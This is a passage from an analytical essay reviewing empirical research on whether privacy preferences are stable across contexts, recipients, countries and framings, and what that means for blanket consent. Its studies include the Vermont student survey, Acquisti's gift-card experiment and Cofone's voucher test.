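The study by Woodruff and colleagues used hypothetical choices and a sample that was not representative of Americans. On average, only about 14 respondents per scenario fell into Westin's "unconcerned" category, so the tests could have missed modest differences. Woodruff and colleagues note that failing to find a correlation does not prove there is none, and that the categories may still reflect something deep about how people view privacy. The categories may also measure something other than preferences, because Westin's three statements are about how businesses behave and how well laws work, and a person can think badly of both without minding a loyalty card. Colnago, Cranor and colleagues list six things that privacy surveys set out to measure,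 including concerns, expectations, preferences and behaviour, and point out that a scale is useful only if it reliably measures the intended one.

In a separate online survey of 6,000 people, Woodruff and colleagues varied only the recipient in Westin's statements. Five of the six groups saw the name of a business in place of general words such as "companies". With the original wording, 37% were fundamentalists and 5% unconcerned. With Amazon's name, 18% were fundamentalists and 25% unconcerned, and with Walmart's the figures were 34% and 16%. Different people answered each version, so the survey cannot show individuals changing category, but a fixed trait should not depend so much on which shop the question mentions.

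The categories look better on stability over time. Woodruff and colleagues ran a pilot in April 2013, two months before Edward Snowden began to reveal mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and the main study in early 2014 with new participants. The share of people in each category did not change significantly. Agreement with the first statement and disagreement with the third each rose by about 0.08 on a four-point scale. Answers changed for only one scenario, about government surveillance of email, which people had become less willing to support. The population as a whole was therefore steady over time, although its answers still depended heavily on the situation.

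The newer need-for-privacy scale did somewhat better in Guo and colleagues' study, but it did not predict overall willingness to share either. Its effect appeared when a message identified someone. Where senders passed on information about other people, participants with a high score (one standard deviation above the mean) accepted 15.1% of fully identifying versions, compared with 25.4% for those with a low score. For versions that identified no one, the figures were 72.3% and 71.2%. A general trait can therefore be real but have an effect in only some contexts, which the model above would count as a person-by-context effect.

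### Do people at least agree about contexts?

Martin and Nissenbaum compared how much Westin's categories and context each affect privacy judgments. They asked 569 respondents to rate how well short descriptions of data sharing met their privacy expectations, and systematically varied who received the data and how the recipient used it. The recipient and the use affected the ratings far more than the respondent's category did. Even the unconcerned judged that the situations, on average, did not meet their expectations, and people in all three categories largely agreed about what counts as a violation.

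In the model's terms, Martin and Nissenbaum found a large context effect and a small person effect, as in Ben's version A. This undermines blanket consent, but it also weakens the case for replacing it with many specific consents. They conclude that policymakers do not need to rely on consumer choice to accommodate differences between consumers, because consumers mostly agree.

Guo and colleagues found much less agreement. When two people judged the same situation from the same position, their answers matched on an average of 59% of the nine versions. Based on overall acceptance rates, two sets of answers picked at random from the whole study would match on about 54%.

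The two studies probably reached different results because they asked different questions. Martin and Nissenbaum asked whether an information flow met people's expectations, which is close to asking about a norm. Guo and colleagues asked whether participants would feel comfortable, a question about preferences. People can agree that a practice is improper but differ over whether they mind it. The studies also covered different situations, and there may be more consensus about what companies may do with data than about what friends may tell each other. Defaults based on norms could therefore work well for much commercial data and still leave many people with settings they would not have chosen.

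### Dependent on context and still predictable

If Ben's answers are 6, 3 and 7 this year and the same again in five years, his preferences are stable over time even though they depend heavily on context. He may have good reasons for them, such as a clinic that once leaked his records and an employer that kept quiet about an illness when it mattered. Someone who knew this history could predict his answers better than someone who knew only that he was "quite private". Group patterns can be stable too. Lovato and colleagues, for example, found a stable ranking of recipients over seven survey periods.

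In Guo and colleagues' data, all 169 participants changed their answers between at least two situations, and two sets of answers by the same person matched for only 64% of the versions. But about 80% of the sets followed a consistent rule, in which adding detail or identifying information never turned a no into a yes.

In *CIDER*, Guo and colleagues also tested whether language models could use a participant's choices in earlier situations to predict their choices in a new one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 65.4% of the time with one earlier situation and 72.5% with six, whereas always guessing yes would be right about half the time. Its predictions were closer to the person's real answers than the other participants' average was in 68% of cases, and further away in 28%. That comparison somewhat favours the model, since the average came from only about four other people. Still, something about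 each person apparently carries over from one situation to the next, even though the answers change.

Each participant completed the study in one sitting of about twelve minutes, so it can't show whether the same people would answer alike a year later. GPT-5.4 also made prediction errors. For the most detailed and identifying messages, it wrongly predicted a yes for 10% of the messages people refused and a no for 55% of those they accepted. Software that acted on these predictions would allow some uses people would refuse, but for messages like these, it would mostly err by withholding information people were willing to share.

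## How comfort with sharing data varies by institution, relationship and personal history

The case against blanket consent depends on its third premise, that people's preferences differ among the uses one agreement covers. Lovato and colleagues tested this for recipients by surveying students at the University of Vermont in 2023 and 2024. They asked how comfortable students were "sharing your personally identifiable data" with each of 17 recipients, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral and higher answers mean more discomfort.

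The privacy questions were part of a larger study of student wellbeing in which participants wore a smart ring and filled in weekly surveys. Seven of the surveys included the questions, and 782 students gave 2,912 sets of answers, an average of about 3.7 each.

| Recipient | Average discomfort | Standard deviation | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 2.23 | 1.17 | 1 to 3 |
| Medical professional | 2.60 | 1.35 | 2 to 3 |
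| Relative | 2.66 | 1.33 | 2 to 3 |
| Researcher | 3.29 | 1.32 | 2 to 4 |
| Employer | 3.60 | 1.42 | 3 to 5 |
| School | 3.76 | 1.40 | 3 to 5 |
| Financial institution | 3.82 | 1.46 | 3 to 5 |
| Non-profit | 4.10 | 1.35 | 3 to 5 |
| Co-worker | 4.16 | 1.51 | 3 to 5 |
| Government official | 4.25 | 1.64 | 3 to 5 |
| Neighbour | 4.34 | 1.47 | 3 to 5 |
| Police officer | 4.38 | 1.71 | 3 to 6 |
| Acquaintance | 4.40 | 1.58 | 3 to 6 |
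| Company (as a customer) | 4.72 | 1.43 | 4 to 6 |
| Social media platform | 4.74 | 1.56 | 4 to 6 |
| Company (not a customer) | 5.52 | 1.39 | 5 to 6 |
| Stranger | 5.87 | 1.38 | 5 to 7 |

Seven of the 17 recipients average below 4 and ten average above it. Suppose a student held the average view of each recipient, and would allow sharing below 4 and refuse it above. A blanket yes would be wrong for ten recipients, and a blanket no would be wrong for seven. The better of the two blanket answers can never be wrong for more than eight of the 17, so this student is close to the worst case.

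The count looks less damaging given that nine of the averages, from employers at 3.60 to acquaintances at 4.40, are within half a point of 4, the neutral rating. Someone whose true rating for non-profits was 4.10 would hardly care whether a non-profit had the data.

### Why the average student is a poor guide

The average of 4.38 for the police could mean that all the students were slightly uneasy, or that some trusted the police and others feared them. The second is closer to the truth, because the middle half of the answers runs from 3 to 6. Answers were also split for all nine recipients near neutral. For each of them, at least a quarter of the answers were on the comfortable side and at least a quarter on the uncomfortable side, so any single default would go against at least a quarter of the answers. For the other eight recipients, the better default would go against a quarter at most.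 Most students, for example, are content for a doctor to have their data and don't want a stranger to have it.

Averages can also make blanket consent look worse than it is for particular people. A blanket no would suit a student who is comfortable sharing only with friends and relatives, since it would be wrong for just two of the 17 recipients, and a blanket yes would suit a classmate who minds only strangers. The published averages can't show how many students are like these two.

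The averages and standard deviations imply that differences between recipients account for roughly 30% of the variance in all the answers. The other 70% combines the person effect, the person-by-context effect and noise, which Lovato and colleagues do not separate. They conclude that a taste for privacy belongs to the relationship and is not an individual trait. Their figures do not fully support this, because a general trait could account for much of the 70%.

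Lovato and colleagues also ranked the recipients by how comfortable each student was sharing data with them, which removes the effect of some students giving higher numbers throughout. If students differed only in how private they were overall, they would all produce the same order. They largely agreed at the two ends, consistently placing friends, medical professionals and relatives among the most trusted, and strangers and unfamiliar companies among the least. In between, researchers, employers, schools, financial institutions and non-profits had a clear order on average, but their positions varied between students. Below them came seven recipients that Lovato and colleagues call interchangeable: co-workers, government officials, neighbours, acquaintances, the police, companies the student buys from, and social media platforms.

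Different students therefore mostly agreed on the outline of the ranking, but this does not show that it was stable over time. Although many students answered several times, Lovato and colleagues pooled the answers for a more robust average and did not follow anyone from one survey to the next. Their analysis therefore does not show whether a student who distrusted the police in January 2023 still did a year later.

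Students rated social media platforms almost the same as companies they buy from (4.74 and 4.72), although what people share on a platform is mostly meant for friends, whom they trust far more. Each extra point of discomfort with platforms was associated with 37% higher odds of having more private account settings, or 34% after controlling for how much social media the student used. Overall, 62% described their profiles as private, 22% as mixed and 16% as public. However, a private profile usually keeps out other users and does little to limit what the platform itself collects, so students who distrusted the platform were using a control that mostly restricted other people.

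### Race, gender and sexual orientation

Students' comfort with sharing data varied more for the police than for any other recipient, and some of that variation was between demographic groups. On average, students of colour were 0.65 of a point less comfortable than white students with the police and 0.52 of a point less comfortable with government officials. They were also less comfortable with employers and financial institutions. The largest gap between any two groups in the study also concerned the police and involved non-binary students, a category Lovato and colleagues used for everyone who chose something other than male or female. These students were also less comfortable than men or women with neighbours, relatives and the government.

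Women were less comfortable than men sharing data with acquaintances, co-workers, neighbours, relatives and medical professionals, but about as comfortable as men sharing it with the police, the government and social media platforms. Men were not less comfortable than women or non-binary students with any recipient. Gay and lesbian students were more uncomfortable than straight students with medical professionals (by 0.71) and employers (0.58). Students who were the first in their families to go to university were more uncomfortable than other students with financial institutions (0.42), their schools (0.38) and researchers (0.35).

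The gap between groups in comfort with sharing data varies by recipient, so one group is not simply more private than another. Women and men differ about sharing with doctors and neighbours, but not with the police. A single privacy score would hide this pattern and show only that women are slightly more private than men.

How much a gap between straight and gay or lesbian students matters for consent also depends on how comfortable students are with the recipient overall. Medical professionals have an average score of 2.60, so even with a gap of 0.71, the average gay or lesbian student is still on the comfortable side of neutral. Employers average 3.60, and a gap of 0.58 brings the average for gay or lesbian students to about 4, where a default that suits most straight students may not suit them.

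The groups still overlap heavily, because a gap of 0.65 is modest relative to a standard deviation of 1.71. If answers in both groups were spread about that widely, a randomly chosen student of colour would be more uncomfortable with the police than a randomly chosen white student only about 60% of the time. An organisation that set its defaults by race would get many people wrong in every group, and there are other objections to doing so.

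Some of these figures also come from small samples. The two surveys that asked about demographics received 741 responses from white students but only 94 from students of colour, 81 from first-generation students and 78 from gay and lesbian students. Each comparison of two groups covers 17 recipients, so with the usual 95% intervals, chance alone would make nearly one gap per comparison look significant on average. The gap over the police is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the smaller gaps for first-generation students are less certain.

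### Childhood adversity and therapy

Lovato and colleagues also asked students about adverse childhood experiences, using a standard list of thirteen questions about life before the age of 18. The questions cover experiences such as living with someone who drank heavily or went to prison, parents separating, violence between adults at home, verbal, physical and sexual abuse, and how often an adult made the child feel safe. In 78% of the responses, the student reported at least one adverse experience, most often living with someone who had a mental illness or being verbally abused by a parent.

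The researchers then counted the kinds of adversity each student had faced. Discomfort rose with the count for seven recipients, in order of effect size: relatives, financial institutions, the police, medical professionals, employers, the government and neighbours. The count made no difference for friends or strangers. This pattern is consistent with early harm teaching people to be wary of particular relationships. A general increase in privacy concern would also have raised discomfort with strangers, although that discomfort already averaged 5.87 on a scale that ends at 7, which left less room for an increase.

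Lovato and colleagues attribute the pattern to power, since the affected recipients are those who have authority over the person or to whom the person is vulnerable. This explanation fits the police, doctors, employers and the government well. It fits neighbours less well, and schools are missing from the list even though they have plenty of authority over students. Power may not be needed to explain why relatives come first, because most of the questions on the list are about harm within the household.

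Research on people with traumatic childhoods partly supports this interpretation. In *Coping with adverse childhood experiences during the COVID-19 pandemic*, mental health providers traced their patients' mistrust to harm by people the patients had once trusted. But the mistrust they described was broader than among the Vermont students, whose comfort with friends did not change with the amount of adversity. One provider spoke of clients who mistrusted most of the people around them. Patients in treatment may have suffered more than the average student, and the providers were giving their own impressions.

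*Trauma, empowerment, and resilience* is a study of people living with HIV in the Canadian province of Manitoba. Most of those interviewed had been through serious hardship, including childhood trauma, violence, racism and stigma about HIV. Several said that trauma had made them less likely to seek health care. This finding is about seeking care rather than sharing data, but a clinic visit creates a record, and someone who distrusts the clinic's staff has reason to distrust what they write down.

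This wariness can be reasonable even when people are well informed. *Childhood adversity and health* points out that trust means accepting vulnerability to someone else and can end in exploitation, so a degree of distrust can be useful. For example, a student whose uncle abused her has good reason not to want relatives to know where she lives.

Some personal histories are also associated with greater comfort. Students in therapy were more comfortable than others sharing data with medical professionals (by 0.48) and researchers (by 0.32). Lovato and colleagues suggest that familiarity reduces discomfort, but it may just as easily be that people who already feel at ease with doctors are more willing to start therapy. Either way, a student's comfort with doctors seems to depend on more than one part of her past, and these can have opposite effects, since many students must have had both a difficult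 childhood and a good therapist.

These results do not establish that adversity causes the discomfort. The researchers fitted a separate model for each recipient, with the number of adverse experiences as the only predictor. If gay or non-binary students also reported more adversity, the gaps by identity and the apparent effect of adversity would partly reflect the same differences. Lovato and colleagues attribute the wide spread in students' comfort with sharing data with the police to divergent lived experience. But the survey did not ask about the most directly relevant history, such as students' own dealings with the police or whether anyone had ever leaked or misused their data.

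### What the Vermont students can stand for

The participants were first-year undergraduates at one university. About 79% of answers to the question about race came from white students, and over 60% of those about gender came from women. All the participants had volunteered to wear a tracking device and answer weekly questions for a research team, so they were probably more comfortable sharing data with researchers than most people are. That may be why researchers ranked fourth out of 17.

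The question asked about "personally identifiable data," which might mean a phone number or a medical history. Students could easily have pictured different information for each recipient, such as a salary for the employer and a diagnosis for the doctor. The differences between recipients may therefore partly reflect what information seems natural to give each one.

In *Who Shares What with Whom?*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked 201 Americans which recipients they would share each of 28 kinds of information with, both online and offline. The answers depended on the combination of information and recipient. More people would share medical records, mental health and addiction history with healthcare providers than with others, and more would share their education and work history with employers. Any comparison of how much people trust doctors and employers should therefore specify the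 information involved.

Liu and colleagues also found that people mostly treated a recipient, such as a bank, the same way online and offline. Friends and colleagues were the exception, since people's answers about online social contacts were more like their answers about banks and businesses than those about friends met in person. This may help explain why the Vermont students put social media platforms next to shops. The sample was small, fairly young and well educated, and the results on recipients come from grouping similar patterns of answers, which doesn't measure how much any one person's answers varied.

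### The same person in different situations

The Vermont survey varied only the recipient, but Guo and colleagues varied whole situations, so their human ratings are better evidence of how far one person's answers carry over from one situation to another. They drew their 60 situations from PrivacyLens, a collection of more than 500 descriptions of people sharing information in violation of a privacy norm. They chose situations that differed in how close the recipient was, whether the message was private or public, and whether the information was about the sender or someone else. In one, John messages his friend Emily about a family crisis affecting another friend, Michael, who is competing with Emily for the same job.

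Each participant kept one role throughout. There were 63 senders, 42 subjects and 64 recipients, so one person might always be John and another always Michael. The participants gave 14,850 answers, and the share of yes answers fell as messages became more detailed and as they identified the person more closely:

| | Identifies nobody | Partly identifies the person | Fully identifies the person |
|---|---|---|---|
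| General | 74% | 57% | 37% |
| Some detail | 68% | 51% | 33% |
| Full detail | 56% | 44% | 29% |

Adding a person's identity to a vague message lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points, about twice the 18-point drop from adding full detail to an anonymous one. People who object to a disclosure may therefore accept sharing much the same facts without a name attached, but a yes-or-no question about "sharing" does not offer that option.

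All 169 participants changed at least one answer between two situations, but this is weak evidence against stable preferences because most participants gave 90 answers. Someone who had one fixed pattern of nine answers and departed from it only once in every forty answers would still show at least one change about 90% of the time.

The average agreement is more informative after accounting for how often answers would match by chance. For the vaguest anonymous version, to which 74% said yes, two answers drawn at random would match about 61% of the time (54% both yes, 7% both no). For the version in the middle of the table, where opinion split almost evenly, they would match 50% of the time. The average across all nine versions is 54%.

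The same person's answers in different situations matched on 64% of the versions, ten percentage points above the 54% expected by chance. Different people's answers about the same situation matched on 59%, five points above chance. Perfect agreement would be 46 points above chance, so knowing what a person said elsewhere provides about a fifth of the possible improvement, and knowing what somebody else said about the same situation provides about a tenth. Both are weak guides, which is bad for blanket consent, which relies on the first, and nearly as bad for a shared default, which relies on the second. Defenders of a general privacy trait can fairly point out that the person was the better guide.

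Some of the disagreement must be noise, but these data can't show how much because nobody rated the same situation twice. If participants would have matched their own answers only 80% of the time on an immediate repeat, then 64% is closer to the achievable limit than it looks. On the other hand, the ten-point advantage over chance may be slightly overstated, because the 54% chance rate pools senders, subjects and recipients. If these roles differed in how often they said yes, two answers from the same role would match by chance more than 54% of the time, and part of the advantage could come from each person having kept the same role.

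How much people agreed with each other also varied widely by context. Guo and colleagues distinguished 320 contexts, each defined by a situation, a role and whether an AI assistant sent the message. Average agreement ranged from 40% to 100%. It was below 53%, no better than chance, in 105 contexts and at least 62% in 115. Only about five people rated each context, so chance accounts for some of this range. Still, the pattern resembles the Vermont results, where students broadly agreed about friends and strangers but disagreed about the police.

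### Differences between countries

The Vermont survey and the one by Liu and colleagues recruited only people in the United States. Several teams have compared countries with vignette studies, in which people rate short descriptions of data uses whose features the researchers vary. This method also lets researchers vary the purpose of the data use, which the Vermont survey left out.

Vitak, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Data Collection and Use Become a Matter of Concern?*, surveyed 329 Americans and 511 Dutch people in May 2019. Each participant rated how much the data use in 32 scenarios concerned them, from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied the recipient, the kind and amount of data, what the recipient would infer and the purpose. A typical scenario might describe an employer's human resources department using a year of someone's emails to judge their mental state.

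Dutch and American respondents both worried more about their employer's human resources department and online data brokers, and less about their doctor. Dutch respondents were less concerned when the recipient was the police or local government, while Americans were more concerned. The Dutch were also less concerned, and Americans more so, when the purpose was preventing crime or fighting terrorism, but the reverse was true for reducing the spread of disease. The Dutch reported more trust in both their national and local government, and Vitak and colleagues offer this as an explanation. They add that Dutch trust in local authorities may since have fallen, after the pandemic and a scandal over racial profiling by the tax office.

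Employers do much worse here than in Vermont, where they were the fifth most trusted of 17. The difference is probably due to what people imagined. A student thinking of an employer may picture a payroll form, but the scenarios described employers searching messages and location records to work out someone's political views or sexual orientation. Many first-year students will also have had little experience with human resources departments.

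Among Americans, the purpose affected the ratings about three times as much as the recipient did. Using the data to improve traffic worried them least, and building a national database of citizens worried them most. Among the Dutch, purpose and recipient mattered about equally. A survey that varies only the recipient therefore misses much of what people care about. However, none of the effects was large. The average rating was 4.20 for Americans and 3.95 for the Dutch, so nearly every scenario worried people, and refusing all of the sharing would have matched how many of them felt. The Dutch sample was representative of the population, while the Americans were Mechanical Turk workers and on average ten years younger.

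In *Contextual Determinants for Users' Acceptance of Personal Data Processing*, Leon, Kobsa and Nguyen (2016) asked 9,625 people in Australia, Canada, China, Germany, India, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States to each judge 24 scenarios as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". The researchers based their analysis on the scenarios in which a commercial service provider received the data, so the results cannot show how people compare sharing data with a company to sharing it with a doctor or the police.

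How the company obtained the data had the largest effect everywhere except Sweden, where the purpose mattered most. People mostly preferred to provide information themselves. Germans seemed to prefer passive collection, but Leon and colleagues suspect a flaw in the study design, because the scenarios with active collection also involved sharing a contact list.

People apparently care whether they agreed to a use of their information, but much more in some countries than in others. Some scenarios stated that the company would use the information as the person had agreed, and others that it would use it to make decisions on the person's behalf. Agreed use raised the odds of acceptance everywhere, by about 1.8 times in India and China, between five and six times in Germany and about 15 times in Sweden. In China, what the person received in return mattered much more than the purpose. However,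 these were imagined agreements to a stated use, and few people who accept a privacy policy could say what they have agreed to.

Separate statistical models for each country predicted the answers better than a single model for all eight. Leon and colleagues considered grouping countries by region but thought it unpromising, because India and China, or the United States and Canada, differed too much. General attitudes also mattered. Americans who were concerned about how companies use data had about half the odds of accepting a given scenario as those who were not. This also supports the view that a general trait exists, though the features of the scenario had larger effects.

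A company that uses one agreement worldwide faces disagreement both between countries and among people within each country. Nationality is also a weak guide to a person's preferences. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, tested the common idea that people in more individualist countries want more control over their data. He surveyed people in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom, which differ on a well-known index of individualism. The British, the most individualist of the three on that index, were the most accepting of data use, and he found no clear link between individualism and a wish for control.

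In Gerdon's experiment, each respondent rated four data uses meant to benefit the public, such as university researchers studying diseases using patient records with names and addresses removed. Gerdon varied the type of data, the recipient, and the terms, which were opt-in, opt-out, or opt-out with approval by an ethics committee. The type of data mattered most. Although health data might seem the most sensitive, it was the most accepted overall, probably because people could see the point of using it. Respondents rated opt-in and opt-out about equally, and tended to rate opt-out with ethics committee approval slightly lower than opt-in. Respondents in Germany were less accepting of public agencies as recipients than those in the other two countries. With all these features held constant, people who trusted the recipient more were more accepting, and people with stronger general privacy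 concerns were less accepting.

Gerdon also provides some evidence on change over time, which the Vermont researchers left aside. In December 2022 and again in May 2023, 1,110 people rated the same four scenarios in the same order. Their average ratings hardly changed when grouped by country, type of data, recipient or terms. Finer comparisons showed some shifts. People in the United Kingdom, for instance, became less willing to let companies use health data and more willing to let universities use it. Five months is a short period for testing an agreement that may last for decades. Averages can also stay steady while people change their answers in opposite directions, and a change in a person's own answer is what matters if her old consent is still in force.

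## How the way of asking changes the answer

A driver may let her garage read the data from her car but refuse the same data to an insurer that could raise her premium. One stable preference can produce both answers because the consequences differ. But if the insurer asks her twice, once with the sharing box already ticked and once with it empty, and she leaves the box alone both times, it will record one agreement and one refusal. The insurer would use the data the same way in either case, so unless she is indifferent, one of those answers does not match her preference.

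A change in who receives the data or why is mostly a change in the situation itself, like the choice between sharing with a garage and sharing with an insurer. One test is whether the person would consider the difference a reason to answer differently once she noticed it. This is sometimes harder to judge than with a pre-ticked consent box. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* examined why people hesitated when a recipient could profit by trading their data, and found that neither the larger number of parties with access nor any added risk explained it. Someone can object to a stranger making money from her test results and still object after reflection, so resale is part of the situation and not just a way of asking.

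A framing effect occurs when describing the same options differently changes people's answers. A default effect is people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing, so opt-in and opt-out rules can produce different results. An endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they have it. Economists look for it by comparing the least money people would accept to give something up with the most they would pay to get it. The first amount is usually higher, and the best-supported explanation is loss aversion, which means people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

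### A $10 card or a $12 card

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, tested for an endowment effect in privacy with real money. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, research assistants offered women entering two clothing shops a gift card for completing a short survey about spending, and 349 took part. The survey was a decoy for the real test, which was the choice between a $10 card that kept purchases anonymous and a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. The assistants presented these same two cards differently to four groups.

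| How the assistants presented the cards | Share who ended up with the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Gave her the $10 card, then offered a swap | 52.1% |
| Let her choose, describing the $10 card first | 42.2% |
| Let her choose, describing the $12 card first | 26.7% |
| Gave her the $12 card, then offered a swap | 9.7% |

Inattention doesn't explain the gap, because in a fifth group, where the anonymous card was also worth more, 95.7% took it. Swapping was also easy, since both bins of cards were within reach. The effect of the order in which the cards were described is less certain than the effect of which card people already held, because it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

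Assuming that no shopper would always swap the card she was given, about 10% would choose anonymity whichever card they started with, about 48% would take the extra $2 either way, and the remaining 42% or so would keep whatever the assistant handed them. Asking that last group about a single use in plain words would still not have revealed a settled preference.

Acquisti and colleagues estimate that shoppers valued their privacy 5.47 times as highly when selling it as when buying it, against an average of 2.92 for ordinary goods. The comparison is shaky because they assumed that each shopper valued her data at either $0 or $2. Their figure therefore amounts to dividing one percentage in the table by another, while the figure for ordinary goods compares amounts of money. The raw gap between 52.1% and 9.7% is the safer result.

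Loss aversion may not fully explain the gap between selling and buying prices for privacy. The marketing scholar Shane Frederick suggested to the researchers that people use a high selling price to signal that their dignity is not for sale, and a low buying price to signal that they shouldn't have to pay for privacy. If so, a shopper who kept the $12 card may have cared about privacy but resented being charged for it.

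### What people admit to

The gift-card shoppers knew they were choosing between two cards. *Strangers on a Plane* (John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2011) looked at cues that people hardly notice. In the first of its four experiments, 890 visitors to the *New York Times* website rated how unethical various acts were and revealed whether they had done them. Half revealed this by answering a yes-or-no question. The others did so by choosing which of two scales to rate the act on, one for people who had done it and one for people who had not.

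Both methods revealed the same information, but asking indirectly raised admissions to intrusive behaviour from 19% to 24%, and admissions to cheating on taxes from 12.9% to 21.7%. Admissions to tame behaviour such as littering did not change significantly. The researchers report that indirect questions made people 1.48 times as likely to admit to intrusive behaviour. This figure averages the ratios for each question, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones.

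In the second experiment, 200 students at Carnegie Mellon University answered questions about topics such as drugs and sex. Some saw a page titled "How BAD Are U???" with a cartoon devil, others an official-looking page with the university crest, and the rest a plain page. The average admission rate was 28% on the devil page, 21% on the plain page and 17% on the official one. A separate group of students had rated the devil page as much less secure than the official one. If students had been responding to risk, they would have admitted to less on the devil page.

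The jokey page may have drawn more admissions by making bad behaviour seem admirable. In a third experiment, with 180 students, it again drew more admissions to intrusive questions (33% against 26%), but the students who saw it did not rate the behaviour as any "cooler". They did find the questions slightly less intrusive. In a fourth experiment, 769 people first sorted either fraudulent emails from spam or endangered fish from other fish. After the fish task, the jokey page still drew more admissions (33% against 29%). After the email task, which presumably put people on their guard, the two pages drew admissions at about the same rate.

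Nobody could check whether the admissions were true. Students in the second experiment did not report being more tempted to confess to things they hadn't done, but people who exaggerate may not say so afterwards. The results also concern embarrassing personal facts, which people may treat differently from browsing records or an address. Within these limits, the fourth experiment gives some hope for consent rules, because a reminder of privacy removed the effect of the page's design. It does not show that people then disclosed the right amount, and someone who worries too much about privacy could be better off without the reminder.

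### The privacy paradox

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how readily they give up their data. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another, shoppers bought from the cheaper of two online stores even when it asked for more sensitive information, and they showed no preference when the prices were equal.

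Part of the gap may come from comparing general attitudes with specific choices. Solove has argued that a general attitude does not commit anyone to a particular choice, which fits Woodruff and colleagues' finding that Westin's categories hardly predicted answers to specific scenarios. People may also misjudge what they have revealed. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, found that participants' impressions of how much they had disclosed differed from the personal information the researchers detected.

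Signing up for a service does not necessarily show that people care little about privacy. They may only value the service, as in the Facebook case, and more than half of the shoppers who held an anonymous card turned down $2 to give up their anonymity. These points weaken the simplest explanation of what remains, which is that people do not care much about privacy and that their behaviour is better evidence than their survey answers. If that explanation is right, blanket consent does little harm and there is little need for regulation.

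A second explanation is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what happens now. The benefit of signing up is immediate and the harm is distant, so people with this bias give away data they meant to protect. If this is right, they need help with self-control, such as protective defaults, cooling-off periods or ways to commit themselves in advance.

Cofone favours a third reading, in which people respond sensibly to risks they cannot estimate because they don't know who will receive their data or what harm could follow. He concludes that the law should give people more information and let them revise earlier decisions, for example by having data erased. In his view, default settings and nudges may be misdirected because they treat an information problem as a failure of willpower.

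Another factor is digital resignation, the feeling that one cannot control what companies do with personal data, although one would like to. *Nobody should control the end user* (2025), a study of Indian internet users, describes research on the related idea of privacy cynicism, in which distrust leads people to disengage. Acquisti and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and sell it more cheaply, which leaves them with even less. A resigned person still cares about privacy, but a clearer notice or a cooling-off period would not help her much if she thinks the company will get the data whatever she answers.

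### Paying to keep options open

Present bias and uncertainty are hard to tell apart because both can make people reverse their choices. Suppose a company offers you $100 today or $125 in a year. You think the company is equally likely to be sound or shaky. A sound company will certainly pay, while a shaky one has a 50% chance of failing in any year. The later payment then has a 75% chance of arriving and is worth $93.75 on average, so you take the $100. If both payments were a year later, the company would have a 75% chance of surviving to make the first and a 62.5% chance of surviving to make the second. The $100 would be worth $75 on average and the $125 about $78, so you would wait for the larger sum. Your choice reverses without any temptation, because a company that survives the first year is more likely to be sound.

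Cofone's experiment relies on a difference in what people would pay for. Someone who knows she gives in to temptation should pay to commit herself early, as a gambler leaves his credit cards at home, while someone who faces unknown risks should pay to keep her options open until she learns more.

A researcher offered 357 Americans a Starbucks voucher for completing a short survey. They could have $5 with no conditions, or $7 if they let him publish their name and favourite drink on a promotional website. They could decide at once or wait for an email with more details about the website. Everyone received the voucher at the same time, regardless of when they decided. In the control group, waiting was free. In a second group, waiting lowered both vouchers by $1, and in a third, deciding at once lowered them by $1.

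| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Decided later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting cost $1 (118) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding at once cost $1 (120) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment. Charging people to wait reduced the share who waited by 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.137), while charging them to decide early raised that share by 39 points.

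This inference has a problem because, in the third group, people who waited could have $5 or $7, while people who decided at once could have $4 or $6. A participant who cared only about the size of the voucher would also have waited, so the 60.8% includes an unknown number of people who just wanted the extra dollar. The small drop in the second group is also weak evidence of attachment to waiting, because only 21.8% waited when it was free, so few people could have been put off.

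The number of people who gave up money is more informative. When waiting cost $1, 17 of 118 people (14.4%) paid to wait. When deciding at once cost $1, 47 of 120 (39.2%) paid to decide at once. Cofone counts only 12 of these 47 as paying for commitment, because the other 35 locked in the public voucher, which doesn't protect against the temptation to disclose. That is reasonable, but chance could easily produce the difference between 17 people and 12. The 35 are also hard for his account to explain, since they took $6 and publicity when they could have had $7 and publicity by answering an email a week later. They probably wanted to get the decision over with.

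Even when waiting was free, 78% of participants decided at once. The experiment cannot separate those who saw no point in keeping their options open from those who disliked having another email to answer, because it did not measure that nuisance. Cofone acknowledges the nuisance and argues that allowing for it would increase the number who value flexibility, which may well be true.

The results do not support the present-bias reading either. People who don't realise they give in to temptation would not pay to resist it, so the test could miss them. The stakes were also low, and the email offered little worth waiting for. It said only that the website would list names and drinks and would not link directly to any company's site.

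The other research Cofone cites supports his view better. Shoppers pay more at stores that protect their privacy when the privacy information is easy to see, which would be less likely if the only problem were impatience. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 67% of American adults said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data. Cofone adds that people who discover an unexpected use of their data usually feel surprise, whereas someone who breaks a diet feels regret. He calls this evidence casual, but it suggests that many of them did not know what they had agreed to.

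### Privacy for its own sake, and privacy as protection

Even people who understand the risks may want privacy for different reasons, so their answers may change in different ways when their data is put to a new use. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* (Lin, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of preference. An intrinsic preference is a wish for privacy for its own sake, such as not wanting a thermostat to record one's movements at home even if nothing would come of it. An instrumental preference is a wish to avoid a consequence, such as a risky driver's wish to keep a tracking device out of the car because an insurer would charge more. An instrumental preference changes whenever the use of the data changes, and it should.

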